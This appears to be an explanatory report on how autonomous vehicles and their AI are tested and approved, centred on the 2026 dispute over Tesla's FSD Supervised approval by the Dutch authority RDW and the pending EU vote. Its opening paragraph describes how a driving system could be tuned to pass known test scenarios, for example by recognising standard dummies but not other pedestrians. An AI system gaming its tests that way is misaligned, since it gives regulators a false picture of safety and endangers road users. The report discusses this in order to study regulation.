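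Under older vehicle rules, a car typically had only to pass a test with a few fixed conditions. Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, explain that newer rules set requirements for a range of conditions and do not limit which cases an authority may test. This makes it harder to design a car just to pass. They warn that a manufacturer could still tune a system to recognise the standard test dummies but not pedestrians in different clothes. Templeton predicted that developers would similarly retrain their systems until the systems passed every simulated scenario the developers knew about. The ITF recommends that authorities keep changing and randomising the scenarios.

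United Nations regulations, which the EU and many countries outside it apply, include separate rules for automated lane keeping (No 157) and for assistance systems that steer and brake under a driver's supervision (No 171). By early 2026, a UN working party had drafted a general regulation on automated driving. The draft combines a safety case with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests on tracks and roads, and reporting once the cars are in use.

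A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Jackson and colleagues compare it to the argument for a new skyscraper. Engineers cannot test a thousand copies of the building, so they calculate whether it will withstand the expected forces. A safety case can combine proofs, test results and fleet records, but one weak part can undermine the whole argument.

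Two voluntary standards also take this approach. UL 4600, first published in 2020 with Koopman as its main author, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover. It does not prescribe a technology or set a maximum crash rate. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, gives guidance on AI in road vehicles, including how to set safety requirements for a learned component and how to manage its training data. Both allow a network that nobody can map, provided the developer can justify relying on it. Whether the justification is accepted depends heavily on who judges it and how much of the evidence they see.

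### The dispute over Tesla's European approval

A dispute over Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) centres on whether a car may be used without full understanding of its control system. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system for use in the Netherlands. EU-wide approval needs votes from 55% of member states, representing 65% of the EU's population.

RDW stresses that the car is not self-driving. The driver may let go of the wheel but remains responsible, and sensors check that her eyes are on the road and her hands are free to take over. In effect, she is the runtime monitor, which reduces what a regulator has to know about the network, but only if she notices mistakes in time. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 50 metres in the 1.5 seconds an average driver needs to react.

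The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, set out its evidence in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, after a parliamentary debate in June. It had tested the system for more than 18 months, including over 1,000 test runs of its own on tracks and public roads. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe and checked how Tesla collected and analysed its figures. Tesla now has to report on the system every month instead of every year. RDW said that, since the approval, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without any "relevant incidents".

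These tests were substantial and included busy cities and extreme weather. But even at the US rate, human drivers would be expected to cause only about 0.2 deaths over 24 million kilometres (about 15 million miles), so the record provides almost no evidence about fatal crashes. It also measures the network and its drivers together, and its value depends on what counts as relevant. RDW later made its own claim more modest, from calling the system safer than other driver assistance systems in April to "at least as safe" in June.

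Tesla's published evidence is weaker. The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026) summarises a Reuters investigation of a comparison Tesla made for Europe of driving with and without its system. Tesla's professional engineers drove the cars with the system for at most hundreds of thousands of miles, while ordinary owners drove the others for hundreds of millions. Seven traffic-safety researchers told Reuters that this made it impossible to compare crash rates. Tesla instead compared measures such as hard braking, indicator use and honking, some of which the researchers considered poor signs of danger. Tesla also states in the study's fine print that the results are not "causal estimates".

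Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that delaying the system in France "will result in deaths". This is Templeton's argument applied to a real case, and it too holds only if the system, with its human supervisor, is safer than the driving it would replace. Tesla's comparison does not show that it is.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels, challenged the approval from the start. Its *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) asked RDW to publish its evidence that the system improves safety beyond what automatic emergency braking and lane keeping already provide. It also asked whether RDW had tested the system at night and in other countries, and whether the car would notice a driver holding a phone. Several questions were about the driver's role in monitoring the system. US investigators had recently concluded that drivers' overreliance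 on assistance systems contributed to two fatal crashes. The US regulator was also investigating whether Tesla's system fails to warn drivers when glare or other conditions impair its cameras.

RDW answered some of these points in June, but says commercial confidentiality sometimes prevents it from giving details. Its general manager, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, had told Reuters, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively", according to ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*. Koopman's proposal allows confidential evidence if somebody independent examines it. RDW is independent of Tesla and did its own tests, so the approval partly meets his demand. But other countries have to vote on a system that most of their researchers cannot assess. The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to reopen the approval, as Gore-Langton (2026) reported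 in *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*.

One of the ETSC's objections was that the system let drivers set a speed well above the limit, which anyone could check without understanding the network. *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (ETSC, 2026) called on the EU to reject this and another speed function. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November RDW approved Tesla's request to lower the maximum margin above the limit from 50% to 10%.

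As of 5 December 2026, EU member states had not voted on Tesla's self-driving system. They are due to discuss it on 15 December, after a delay reported in Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). In late November, *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026) counted support from 12 of the 15 countries Tesla needs. On 4 December France said it would vote in favour, although its transport minister had refused the system in July (Loupia, *La France votera pour la conduite assistée de Tesla dans l’UE*, 2026). The European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before any EU-wide approval, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*.
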